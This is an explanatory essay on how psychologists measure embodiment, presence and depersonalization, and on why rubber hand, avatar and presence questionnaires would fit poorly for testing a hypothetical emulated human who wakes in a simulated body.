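# Measuring embodiment, presence and dissociation in an emulated human

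## What would be measured in an emulated human, and why?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which matches someone's outputs without the inner workings behind them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. An emulation would also need a body of some kind, because a brain receives nerve impulses from the eyes and skin and sends others to the muscles. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016)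 argues that even an uploaded person would need a body, because planning and judgement depend on networks closely tied to sensing and moving. The emulation could do without a stomach or lungs, but something would have to supply the signals. This could be a simulated body, a software model that sends the emulation its bodily sensations and carries out its movements, or a robot that does the same in the physical world.

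No human emulation exists. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in that detail was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Teams had run models approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and only as tests of feasibility. In November 2026, the journalist 许 reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* on a virtual fly in which researchers had joined each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, judged that nobody had uploaded even a fly. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over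 five years, though questions about its feasibility remain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Any claim about the experience of an emulated person is therefore, for now, an inference from living people.

### A person who wakes and feels unreal

Suppose a woman dies after agreeing to let a laboratory scan her brain, and her emulation wakes in a virtual bedroom. She sees her hand touch the blanket and feels the cloth a third of a second later. She has no heartbeat and can't feel herself breathing. When the staff ask how she is, she says she knows her name and remembers the hospital, but her arms seem to belong to somebody else and the room looks like a film set. Some living people with healthy hearts and nerves describe much the same experience.

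Engineers could easily give her such a body without meaning to. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a simulated fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges several limitations. Brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds, which may be too slow for some behaviours. The team chose by hand, and somewhat arbitrarily, how the activity of particular neurons should translate into movement. Hormones and inner states such as hunger were largely missing. A human body model built the same way would start with delayed signals and little or no signalling from inside the body.

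Watching her walk across the room would not be enough to rule out these faults. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body in the Eon demonstration already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only had to switch on. On this view, even a random signal could have produced something that looked like a fly. Tuthill and three co-authors then built such a case in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They fed sensory signals from a simulated fly body into a model based on the wiring of *C. elegans*, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. By the same reasoning, a simulated human body with good built-in reflexes could walk normally even if the emulated person felt nothing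 in her feet.

Someone has to ask the emulated woman whether she feels unreal, test her, and then work out why she answers as she does. If she does feel unreal, the simulated body or the model of her brain may be at fault. She may also have felt this way on and off for forty years before the scan, or she may feel it because the staff have just told her what she is. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that an emulation which replicates all the functions of a human brain must also replicate its propensity for mental disorder, and that flaws in construction would be a further source of trouble. A faster touch signal would help if the simulated body were at fault, but might do nothing if she had the feeling before the scan.

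### Embodiment, presence, depersonalization and derealization

Her complaint combines several experiences that psychologists distinguish. Embodiment is the experience of having a body, and researchers usually divide it into ownership (this body is mine), agency (I am the one moving it) and self-location (I am where my body is). *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) ties both ownership and agency to prediction. The brain predicts what a movement will feel like, and when the feedback matches the prediction, the sense of owning and controlling the limb grows stronger.

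The parts of embodiment usually occur together, but they are easily separated. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient has ownership of the leg but no agency over the kick. A person moving a cursor across a screen has agency over it but does not feel that it is part of her body. In an out-of-body experience, people feel that they are floating near the ceiling and looking down at a body they still recognise as theirs. Their self-location is wrong, but some ownership remains.

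Presence is the feeling of being in a place. Psychologists study it mostly in virtual reality, where participants know that the place is a computer model. A man playing a racing game on a laptop can feel that his hands are his own, that he controls them and that he is sitting in his chair, without feeling that he is on the track. If he wears a headset that shows a deep pit but gives him no virtual body, he may still feel present there and step back from the edge.

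Depersonalization and derealization are forms of dissociation, a disruption of the normal unity of experience, memory and self. Depersonalization is a feeling of detachment from one's own body, thoughts or emotions. A teacher hears herself teaching and feels as if she is watching from somewhere behind her voice, while the classroom still looks real. Derealization is a feeling that the surroundings are unreal, distant or lifeless. A man driving home finds that his street looks flat, like painted scenery, while his hands on the wheel still feel like his own. In both cases, the person knows that it is only a feeling. If the man believed that the street really was scenery, he would have a delusion instead.

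These feelings overlap with failures of embodiment and presence but are distinct from them. The teacher may feel cut off from her emotions but have no complaint about her arms. A volunteer who never accepts a virtual arm as his own has no psychiatric symptom, and the virtual arm may simply be a poor one. The driver knows which street he is in and feels present there, but it seems lifeless to him.

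The part of the definition about knowledge is awkward to apply to an emulation. The woman in the virtual bedroom correctly believes that her room is not physical and that her arms are not the ones she was born with. Derealization would be a flat, distant quality in what she sees, which she could experience or not in a simulated room, just as a living person could in a physical one. If a question asked her only whether her surroundings were unreal, she might say yes while feeling perfectly at home, because the question doesn't separate the belief from the feeling.

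### The rubber hand illusion and the full-body illusion

Most laboratory measures of embodiment come from experiments in which healthy people briefly experience a body part, or a whole body, that is not theirs as their own. The best known is the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen introduced in 1998. The participant rests an arm on a table behind a screen, and a lifelike rubber hand lies beside it in full view. In the synchronous condition, the experimenter uses two paintbrushes to stroke the rubber hand and the hidden hand in the same place at the same time. In the asynchronous condition, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of sync, so the participant sees and feels the touches at different moments.

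After each round, the participant rates statements such as "the rubber hand felt like my own" and indicates where his hidden hand seems to be, often by reading a number off a ruler. Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues describe three effects. People feel that the rubber hand belongs to them, feel the touch in the wrong place, and judge their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. This shift in judged position is called proprioceptive drift. Some experimenters also threaten the rubber hand, for instance by bending a finger far enough back to hurt a real one, and record the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands.

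The asynchronous condition is the control. The participant sees the same rubber hand and feels the same brush for the same length of time, but the seen and felt strokes no longer coincide. Ownership ratings are high after synchronous stroking and low after asynchronous stroking. The usual explanation is that the brain treats a seen touch and a felt touch as one event when they coincide, and so assigns the seen hand to the body. Researchers dispute how much of the difference comes from what participants expect to feel.

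The full-body illusion applies the same procedure to the person as a whole. In a version that Lenggenhager and colleagues devised, the participant wears a headset showing video from a camera about two metres behind him, so he sees his own body from behind, a little way in front of him. The experimenter strokes his back with a stick, and he sees each stroke either as he feels it (the synchronous condition) or after a delay (the asynchronous condition). The experimenter then switches off the video, guides him backwards with his eyes covered, and asks him to walk to where he had been standing. After synchronous stroking, people tend to stop too far forward, nearer to where they saw the body. Like the rubber hand illusion, this one alters which objects count as part of the body, but it also alters self-location, meaning where participants feel themselves to be.

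The woman's whole simulated body is like the rubber hand in this respect: it is a new object, and she will accept it as hers, if she does, partly because what she sees of it agrees with what she feels. If touch always came a third of a second late, she would be in something like the asynchronous condition for as long as the model ran. But a volunteer who rejects the rubber hand still has his own, while she would have no other body. Sessions that last minutes cannot show whether she would get used to the lag within a week or develop the lasting detachment that some patients describe.

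### Three meanings of "psychologically normal"

Suppose the tests work, and the woman has a score for depersonalization. Calling that score normal might mean that it falls within the human range, which researchers establish by testing a large sample of living people. It might mean that the score matches the one she got on the same tests while she was alive. Or it might mean that whatever she feels does not distress her or stop her from doing what she wants to do.

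Engineers will tend to compare an emulation with the original person's baseline. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose batteries of tests for emulations. They define fidelity as the correspondence between the real person and the model, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. They also expect that leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality, needs and goals. A departure from baseline would therefore not prove a technical fault, since a faithful copy might well react to learning that it no longer had a biological body.

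Clinicians put more weight on suffering and function than on how rare an experience is. Krzanowski and Krzanowski take their definition of mental disorder from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which requires a clinically significant disturbance in cognition, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that such disturbances usually come with distress or impairment in some important area of life. Neither definition requires an experience to be rare. According to the textbooks that Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite, psychiatry has no agreed meaning of "abnormal".

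The meanings can disagree in almost any combination, as some invented cases show.

| Invented case | Within the human range | Unchanged from baseline | Free of distress and impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's severe, lifelong depersonalization carries over exactly | No | Yes | No |
| A woman who almost never felt detached now does so as often as the average person, and hardly minds | Yes | No | Yes |
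| A man no longer feels hunger or a pulse, scores far outside the norms, and finds it restful | No | No | Yes |
| A violinist's scores are average and match her old ones, but a slight lag in her fingertips keeps her from playing | Yes | Yes | No |

The man with lifelong depersonalization is the hardest of these cases. His emulation is a technical success, but he is as miserable as ever. A laboratory that compared him only with his own baseline would find no problem, and one that compared him only with population norms might spend months looking for a fault in a simulated body that had none. Both checks would miss the violinist's problem because the questionnaires don't cover it. A laboratory needs the baseline to find out whether the simulated body has changed someone, but not to decide whether that person needs help.

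### Reliability and validity

These judgements all depend on the quality of the test. Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are across items, occasions or testers. Linssen and Koene mention one way to check it, which is to split a questionnaire into two halves and see whether people score alike on both. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for checking consistency across items, approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the rest. Another check is to give the same people the same test some weeks apart.

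A test's reliability over time limits how small a change from baseline it can detect. If scores in the population have a standard deviation *s* and the test has a reliability *r*, the standard error of a single score is *s*√(1 − *r*), and that of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of a difference is about 6.3 points, so a person's score has to move by more than 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95 percent level. With a reliability of 0.95, that threshold falls to about 6 points. An emulation's score that was eight points above its baseline would therefore count as a change only on the more reliable test.

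Validity is how far a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the standard point that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. For example, proprioceptive drift can be measured precisely with a ruler, and for years researchers used it as an objective sign that a participant had taken on the rubber hand. Yet Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues cite work by Rohde and colleagues suggesting that drift may arise in people who have no feeling of owning the hand. Drift may therefore reflect an adjustment in the sense of position and have little bearing on whether the hand feels like one's own.

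Psychologists validate a test on people who represent the population it is for, and no such sample has ever included an emulation. Good results in living people therefore give some reason to expect a test to work on an emulation, but don't prove that it will. Comparing scores with the baseline requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in two groups, or in one person at two times. Invariance could fail without anyone noticing. A living volunteer who rates how far a virtual room felt like "the place where I was" can compare it with the laboratory and takes off the headset to answer, while the woman in the virtual bedroom would still be in the room when she answered.

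## What do embodiment questionnaires measure?

Most embodiment questionnaires descend from nine statements that volunteers rated on a seven-point scale in Botvinick and Cohen's original rubber hand experiment. *The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* (Tosi, Kalckert and colleagues, 2024) lists the three that describe the illusion. One is about feeling the touch where the brush strokes the rubber hand, another is about the brush on the rubber hand seeming to cause the touch, and the third reads "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". The other six describe things that Botvinick and Cohen did not expect anyone to feel, such as having an extra hand, so a participant who agreed with those too might simply have been agreeing with everything.

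Botvinick and Cohen wrote these statements to detect a brief change in what feels like part of the body. Later researchers added statements, replaced the hand with a whole body and moved the experiment into virtual reality, but the purpose stayed the same. The staff looking after an emulated person would instead want to know whether she has the ordinary feeling of having a body, which most people never notice. A high score on the existing scales is weak evidence of this feeling, and on one of them a person who feels perfectly normal can't get a high score.

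### The structure of the rubber hand illusion

In *What is embodiment?* (2008), Longo, Schüür and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to break the experience of embodiment into parts. They regarded the rubber hand illusion as a substitute for the ideal experiment, which would compare a person who has a body with a person who has none. Because the body is always there, they could only study how people come to experience an additional object as part of their body. The scales that followed have the same limitation.

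Longo and colleagues asked five people to describe the illusion freely and turned the transcripts into 27 statements. Then 131 current and prospective students at University College London had their hands stroked for 60 seconds in each of two conditions, synchronous and asynchronous, and rated the statements from −3 to +3 after each. The researchers analysed the ratings with principal component analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to rate alike and gives each person a score for each group. Four components accounted for 55.3 percent of the variation in the synchronous ratings.

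| Component | What the statements describe | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment of rubber hand | The rubber hand is mine, is where my hand is, and would move if I wanted | 26.3% |
| Loss of own hand | I can't move my own hand or tell where it is, or it has disappeared | 12.2% |
| Movement | My hand is moving towards the rubber hand, or the rubber hand towards mine | 9.0% |
| Affect | The experience is interesting and enjoyable, and the touch is pleasant | 7.8% |

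The largest component contained ten statements, and a second analysis split these into ownership (five statements), location (three) and agency (two). This gave statistical support to a division that philosophers and neurologists had already proposed. Average ratings for ownership and location were positive after synchronous stroking and negative after asynchronous stroking. Ratings for agency were negative after both, as one would expect when neither hand moves.

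A fifth component, which appeared only in the asynchronous condition, covered numbness, pins and needles, and a sense that the experience of one's hands was less vivid than normal. Longo and colleagues called it deafference and proposed that the brain may suppress signals from the real hand when the seen touch conflicts with the felt one. These ratings suggest that asynchronous stroking has unpleasant effects of its own, although most experimenters treat it as a neutral control.

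Longo and colleagues did not report Cronbach's alpha for any component. They argued that the method was reliable because the same four components emerged in both conditions. This is some evidence of reliability, but the same people rated the same statements both times. When Romano and colleagues later gave the 27 statements to a larger group, they found three components: embodiment of the rubber hand, disembodiment of one's own hand, and physical sensations. They could separate ownership, location and agency only in a less satisfactory solution, so these may be distinct experiences that rise and fall together in this illusion.

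Tosi and colleagues analysed a typical short questionnaire, using pooled ratings from 195 people. It had two statements about ownership, two about touch and four controls. They used exploratory graph analysis, which links two statements in a network if their ratings remain correlated after controlling for all the others, then identifies clusters. The ownership and touch statements formed one cluster, but when the team repeated the analysis on resampled data, the touch statements sometimes formed a separate cluster. The correlation between ownership and touch statements was 0.82 when the rubber hand was near the real one and 0.74 when it was more than 35 centimetres away.

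This matters because many experimenters average the two kinds. Tosi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used a balloon as the false hand. People agreed that they felt the touch on the balloon but denied that the balloon was their hand. An average could therefore fall near the middle of the scale for someone who feels touch in the right place on an object that he doesn't regard as part of himself.

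The control statements did not work as controls should. Ratings of "the rubber hand was part of my body" correlated at 0.65 with ratings of the statement about one's real hand turning rubbery. Some of the controls may describe real parts of the illusion, since people can be made to feel that they have two right hands. Some people may also agree more readily with any odd statement, and suggestion could also explain the correlation. Tosi and colleagues advise researchers to compare the synchronous condition with the asynchronous one rather than subtract the control ratings. An emulated person's report about her own body would have no such comparison unless the staff deliberately disturbed her signals.

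### Peck and Gonzalez-Franco's 16 items

As virtual reality improved, each laboratory adapted the rubber hand statements to whole virtual bodies in its own way. In *Avatar Embodiment. Towards a Standardized Questionnaire*, Gonzalez-Franco and Peck (2018) reviewed more than 30 of these experiments and found their results impossible to compare. Nearly all (96 percent) asked about ownership, but only about half asked about agency or about where the body seemed to be. Gonzalez-Franco and Peck collected 25 common questions under six headings: ownership, agency, touch, location, appearance, and response to events such as a threat.

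Peck and Gonzalez-Franco (2021), in *Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire*, then tested the list on 443 completed questionnaires from nine of their own experiments, whose tasks ranged from judging distances to grasping virtual objects. Some experiments gave participants a full virtual body and others only a hand. They dropped three questions that could not apply to every experiment, because they mentioned a mirror or a particular harm, and four more that had little in common with the rest. Principal component analysis of the remaining 18 questions produced five factors, including location. The location factor consisted of two statements, one about seeming to have more than one body and the other about feeling a touch somewhere between the physical body and the virtual one. Its alpha was only 0.52, so they removed that factor.

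The decision was reasonable for those two statements, which are hard to understand. Alpha also tends to be low when a factor has so few items, and a longer set of clear questions about location might have done better. The final questionnaire has 16 items, and only R12 is directly about where the body is. People answer each item on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of the four subscale scores is the mean of its items, and the total score, called Embodiment, is the mean of the four subscale scores.

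| Subscale | Items in the mean | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | R1 to R6, R9 and R16 | 8 |
| Response | R4, R6 to R9, and R15 | 6 |
| Ownership | R5 and R10 to R14 | 6 |
| Multi-Sensory | R3 and R12 to R16 | 6 |

Many items count towards two subscales, so they have unequal influence on the total. The last column below follows from the formulas.

| Item | Statement, shortened | Share of total |
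|---|---|---|
| R1 | I felt out of my body | 3.1% |
| R2 | My real body and the virtual body were drifting together | 3.1% |
| R3 | The virtual body's movements were influencing mine | 7.3% |
| R4 | My real body was turning into an avatar | 7.3% |
| R5 | My real body was taking on the virtual body's posture or shape | 7.3% |
| R6 | I seemed to be wearing different clothes from the ones I came in | 7.3% |
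| R7 | My body had changed | 4.2% |
| R8 | I felt a certain sensation when I saw a certain thing | 4.2% |
| R9 | A certain thing could affect my own body | 7.3% |
| R10 | The virtual body was my body | 4.2% |
| R11 | The virtual body looked like my real one | 4.2% |
| R12 | My body was where I saw the virtual body | 8.3% |
| R13 | I could control the virtual body as if it were mine | 8.3% |
| R14 | I felt a touch where I saw the virtual body touched | 8.3% |
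| R15 | Something touching the virtual body caused the touch I felt | 8.3% |
| R16 | My body was touching a certain thing | 7.3% |

The researcher fills in the "certain things" to suit the experiment. The item about clothes has 1.75 times the influence of R10, even though R10 is the plainest statement of ownership in the list.

The four subscales have respectable alphas, from 0.72 to 0.82. In one of the nine experiments, people who saw a virtual body in place of their own averaged 3.43, and people who saw no body averaged 2.08. The older 25-item scoring did not clearly separate the two groups. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco also take the wider spread of the new scores as a sign of sensitivity, but random error would widen the spread too. They checked the questionnaire on the same experiments they used to build it. The HRI Scale Database, which reviews scales for research on people and robots, rates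 the questionnaire at 85 percent on its *Perceived Embodiment* page. The reviewers marked it down because it had too few people per item and its factor structure was not tested further.

### What a person at home in her body would score

Peck and Gonzalez-Franco propose that the score can be interpreted without a control condition. They take a score of 7 to mean that someone was highly embodied and a score of 1 to mean that she did not experience embodiment at all. They were writing about avatars, the virtual bodies that represent people in virtual reality, and did not work out what an ordinary person in an ordinary body would score. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies their formulas to three invented women.

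The first woman feels wholly at home in her body. She answers 1 to items R1 to R7 because she does not feel displaced, transformed or oddly dressed. She takes "the virtual body" to mean the body she has, and answers 7 to R8 to R16 because that body is hers, is where she sees it, and moves and feels as it should. The second woman feels out of her body, so she answers 7 to R1, but her other answers are the same. The third feels wholly estranged from her body. She feels displaced and transformed in every way the questionnaire lists, and denies that the body is hers or that she can control it or feel with it.

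| | At home | At home, but "out of my body" | Wholly estranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 2.5 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ownership | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-Sensory | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Embodiment | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The woman who feels entirely normal scores 4.6 out of 7. Feeling out of her body would raise her score, and to reach 7 she would also have to agree that her real body was turning into an avatar and that her clothes had changed. The estranged woman scores only 1.25 points lower. Her 3.4 is close to the mean of 3.48 for 101 living people whom the researchers gave a full-body avatar, so nobody would guess from her total that anything was wrong.

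The scoring makes sense for the people it was meant for. Someone who puts on a headset already has a body, so if she takes on the avatar she may well feel that her body has changed, which is a sign of success. To her, "I felt out of my body" may even mean that she has left her old body for the new one. An emulated woman who had settled into her simulated body months ago should feel no such change, so her total would fall as she got used to it. The Ownership and Multi-Sensory subscales are less misleading than the total, but R5 and R3 still keep her from reaching 7 on them.

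### The Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire

A second scale from the same period avoids this problem by measuring change separately. In *Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire*, Roth and Latoschik (2019) started with 13 questions that they and others had used with virtual mirrors, reworded them for general use and added three. They tested these with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states beforehand which items belong together and checks whether the answers fit. They dropped four items, and the remaining 12 fit well. The journal version, *Construction of the Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire (VEQ)*, appeared in 2020.

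Four items measure ownership: the virtual body felt like my body, its parts felt like my body parts, it felt human, and it belonged to me. Another four measure agency: its movements felt like mine, I was controlling them, I was causing them, and they were in sync with my own. The last four are about changes in the form or appearance of one's own body and in its weight, height and width. People answer each item from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages each group of four separately. The alphas were 0.78 for ownership, 0.76 for agency and 0.77 for change. The paper reports a sample of 196 for the factor analysis, but the three experiments it describes had 168 participants in total, nearly all students in their early twenties.

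The ownership and agency factors were closely related, with a correlation of 0.69. Change barely correlated with either, at 0.17 with ownership and −0.16 with agency. This is a good reason not to add change scores to ownership scores, even for avatars. With separate scores, the woman at home in her body would get 7 for ownership, 7 for agency and 1 for change, and a reader could see that nothing was wrong.

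Roth and Latoschik also tested whether the scores depend on what people see. In one experiment, 25 people wore a headset and saw an avatar from its eye position, while another 25 saw one in a projected mirror with their own bodies still in view. The headset group scored higher on change (3.40 against 2.61) but not on ownership or agency. Neither letting people design their own avatar nor reproducing their gaze and facial expressions made a significant difference to any of the three scores. Either these features matter little or the groups, of about 17 to 25 people each, were too small to show an effect.

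The most useful experiment for judging a simulated body tested the effect of delay. Twenty-two students moved their arms and watched an avatar follow after about 90, 207 or 353 milliseconds, or after a delay that varied unpredictably. Scores for ownership and agency were lowest at 353 milliseconds, while scores on the change scale did not vary with delay. An older questionnaire adapted from rubber hand research found no significant differences in the same sessions. The longest delay is close to the third of a second by which touch lags in the virtual bedroom, so an emulated woman might well report less ownership too. But only the picture was delayed in the experiment, and the students still had normal signals from their own arms, which the emulated woman would not have.

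The questionnaire has no items on self-location. Roth and Latoschik reason that people usually lose track of where they are only in disorders such as out-of-body experiences, and that designers of virtual reality try to put the user in the right place. A laboratory checking an emulation could not assume that her sense of location was intact, because a mismatch between her simulated eyes and balance organs, for example, might make her feel that she was somewhere behind her own head.

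### Taking on a body and having one

A few studies directly address whether embodiment in an avatar resembles embodiment in one's own body. Cassandra Crone and Rachel Kallen developed an 11-item embodiment questionnaire for psychologists and therapists who use virtual reality. Their dataset, *Measuring Virtual Embodiment* (2024), combines it with scales for agency, body connection and kinaesthetic sense, the rubber hand statements, and a test of how well people sense the position of their arms, both in virtual reality and out of it. *Tools to enhance VR tech use in practical application*, a summary from their university, Macquarie, reports that the questionnaire has good reliability and a structure close to that of the rubber hand statements. It also reports that, once the body is moving, embodiment in an avatar does not align directly with embodiment in the physical body.

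That finding counts against using an avatar scale as a test of ordinary embodiment. It isn't decisive, because healthy people probably differ little in how strongly they feel that their bodies are their own, and a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. A sample that included people with lasting detachment from their bodies would provide a fairer test.

Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025), in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*, measured the illusion without rating scales. They argued that nobody knows how far apart the steps on such a scale are. The step from "slightly agree" to "agree" may be larger or smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and people are least sure which rating to choose when an experience is unfamiliar. In a study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make one line look longer than another, a seven-point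 scale failed to detect differences that anyone can see.

The alternative was a sorting task. Participants arranged 13 pictures on a screen, placing similar bodily experiences close together and different ones far apart. One picture stood for the rubber hand they had just experienced, one for normal bodily feelings and one for an empty glove. The other ten stood for familiar but unusual bodily experiences, such as a "dead" hand, a muscle cramp, drunkenness and deep relaxation. Each person did this repeatedly with changing sets of pictures, and a computer combined the arrangements into a map.

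In the first experiment, with 24 people in the main comparison, the rubber hand lay much further from the empty glove after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking (0.92 against 0.24, in units of the map). But its distance from normal bodily feelings was about the same (0.80 against 0.85). After synchronous stroking, the rubber hand no longer felt like an object, but it didn't clearly feel like a normal hand either. The researchers also placed it on a dimension from 0 to 1 that they interpreted as embodiment, where it scored 0.60 after synchronous stroking and 0.05 after asynchronous stroking. In a second experiment, with 26 people, it scored 0.56 after synchronous stroking.

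The sorting task was no better than a questionnaire at detecting the illusion, and in the first experiment three ordinary ownership ratings separated the conditions somewhat more sharply. The map also depends on which pictures the researchers choose and how they label its dimensions, and participants had answered the ownership questions just before they sorted. Still, the result fits other studies, in which ratings of the rubber hand typically stop about two thirds of the way up the scale. Normal bodily feeling came out at 0.85 on the same dimension in the second experiment's map, which suggests that it is below the maximum, perhaps because exercise or deep relaxation makes people feel their bodies more strongly than usual. If so, a laboratory that expected a healthy emulation to give the highest possible rating would be expecting more than most living people feel.

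All these methods also leave out what Liang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Experiential ownership and body ownership are different phenomena*, call experiential ownership, the sense that I am the one having an experience. In a rubber hand experiment with 34 people, asynchronous stroking weakened the feeling of looking at one's own hand, but most participants still agreed that "it was me who felt touched". In a further experiment, the team waited until five seconds after the brushing had stopped. People who had received synchronous strokes now tended to feel that they still owned the hand but denied that they were the one feeling touched. This result is less persuasive, since nobody was touching them by then, but the first is enough to show that a person can reject a hand and still regard the sensations as hers. An emulated woman might do the reverse, accepting her arms while feeling that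 the touches on them happened to nobody in particular, and she could still get the highest possible score on an ownership scale.

### Statements that assume a second body

Much of the wording assumes that the respondent has two bodies to compare, as a living person in a headset does, one in the chair and one on the screen. Four of Peck and Gonzalez-Franco's items, which make up a quarter of the total, have no clear meaning for someone with only a simulated body: the real body drifting towards the virtual one (R2), the virtual body's movements influencing one's own (R3), the real body turning into an avatar (R4), and the real body taking on the virtual body's shape (R5). The woman in the virtual bedroom might reasonably answer 1 because none of this is happening, or 7 because she thinks her real body has been replaced. Roth and Latoschik's item about the virtual body moving in sync with one's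 own movements has the same problem, unless she takes "my own movements" to mean the movements she intends.

To answer other items, she would only need to remember a body. She could say whether her new arms look like her old ones (R11), whether her body has changed (R7), or whether its weight, height or width has changed, as in the Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire. But she would have to know whether to compare her current body with the one she had before the scan or with the simulated one she had yesterday.

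The statements that look safest have a subtler fault, because the emulated woman could agree with them as facts without reporting a feeling. A living volunteer who agrees with "I felt as if the virtual body was my body" (R10) is reporting an illusion. For her the statement is true, since she has no other body, and she could rate it 7 even if her arms felt like somebody else's. The same problem affects the item about the body being where she sees it (R12) and the Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire item about the virtual body belonging to her.

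If someone put a false hand beside her simulated one and stroked both, the rubber hand statements would measure how readily she takes on a new hand, as they do in living people, rather than how she feels about the hand she already has.

Some statements describe a person's own body without mentioning another. One is "I felt out of my body", provided that agreement counts against embodiment. Others are several of the statements that Longo and colleagues grouped under "loss of own hand" and "deafference": my hand had disappeared, I couldn't tell where it was, it was numb, it seemed less vivid than normal. These statements are much closer to the complaints of the woman in the virtual bedroom than anything in the ownership group. In the 2008 study, the hand sensations were side effects of a minute of stroking in young people with healthy hands, and the study gives no norms for how often people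 feel such things in daily life.

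## Can a questionnaire measure the feeling of being somewhere?

Presence questionnaires have the same problem as embodiment questionnaires, but with places instead of bodies. They were written for someone who stands in a laboratory while a headset shows her somewhere else, and many of the questions compare the two places. Researchers still rely on them heavily. *A Separate Reality* (2022), a review by the virtual reality researcher Mel Slater and colleagues, cites a survey of more than 1,200 papers on measuring presence, in which 86 percent of papers used subjective measures and 12 percent used both subjective and objective ones.

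### What the three main scales ask

Witmer and Singer published their Presence Questionnaire in 1998. They defined presence as the experience of being in one place while physically in another, and most of their 32 questions are about the conditions they expected to produce it. Slater, Usoh and Steed asked more directly about the experience in a short questionnaire, the SUS. In 2001 Schubert and colleagues drew on both to build the Igroup Presence Questionnaire, or IPQ. It has one general question about "being there" and 13 others, which factor analysis sorted into spatial presence, involvement and realness.

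| Questionnaire | What its authors take presence to be | Sample questions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Witmer and Singer | Being in one place while physically in another, thanks to control, rich sensation, few distractions and realism | How much could you control events? How natural did your interactions seem? How much delay was there between your actions and their outcomes? |
| SUS | Taking the virtual place for one's reality, and remembering it as a place | Did you have a sense of being there? Were there times when the virtual place was your reality? Was it more like images you saw or somewhere you visited? |
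| IPQ | Feeling surrounded by a place and able to act in it, attending to it, and finding it real | Did the virtual world surround you? How aware were you of the real world around you? How real did the virtual world seem? |

Slater has long objected that Witmer and Singer's questionnaire covers only the supposed causes of presence, not the sensation of being there. *A Separate Reality* makes a related objection to questions about involvement, which is that a person can be bored by a room, or lost in thought, and still feel that she is in it. The IPQ includes a question about being captivated by the virtual world, so a woman who was bored in a perfectly convincing bedroom would get a lower score.

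### Place illusion and plausibility illusion

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, divided presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the feeling of being in the place the system depicts. Plausibility illusion is the feeling that what seems to be happening there is really happening. Participants have these feelings even though they know for certain that they are not there and that the events are not happening. Slater argued that when both illusions occur, people respond to the virtual scene as they would to a real one.

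Place illusion depends on what psychologists call sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensations change as a person moves. When someone turns her head to the left, the view shifts to the right, and when she leans sideways, she sees what was hidden behind a cup. A headset that follows these rules gives her the same kind of evidence about where she is that she has always had. If she leans in to look at the cup and sees pixels, the illusion breaks.

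Plausibility depends on events. According to *A Separate Reality*, the surroundings should respond to what the participant does, and some events she didn't cause should involve her, as when a virtual stranger smiles at her. A scene that imitates something she knows well should also match what she knows. In a virtual version of a 1983 rock concert, some people noticed that the drummer was out of time, and one thought it odd that nobody in the audience was smoking. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on the desk. But when a whale swam between tall buildings in a treatment for fear of heights, people accepted it without comment.

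The two illusions may well strengthen and weaken together. Slater and colleagues cite two experiments that could distinguish them and one with unclear results. The distinction would still be useful to an engineer. If the view in the virtual bedroom lagged behind the woman's head movements, she might lose the sense of being in a room at all. If the nurse who came in never looked at her, she might feel that she was in a room where nothing was really happening. And if the bedroom copied her own, she would know it so well that a drawer opening the wrong way might be enough to spoil the illusion.

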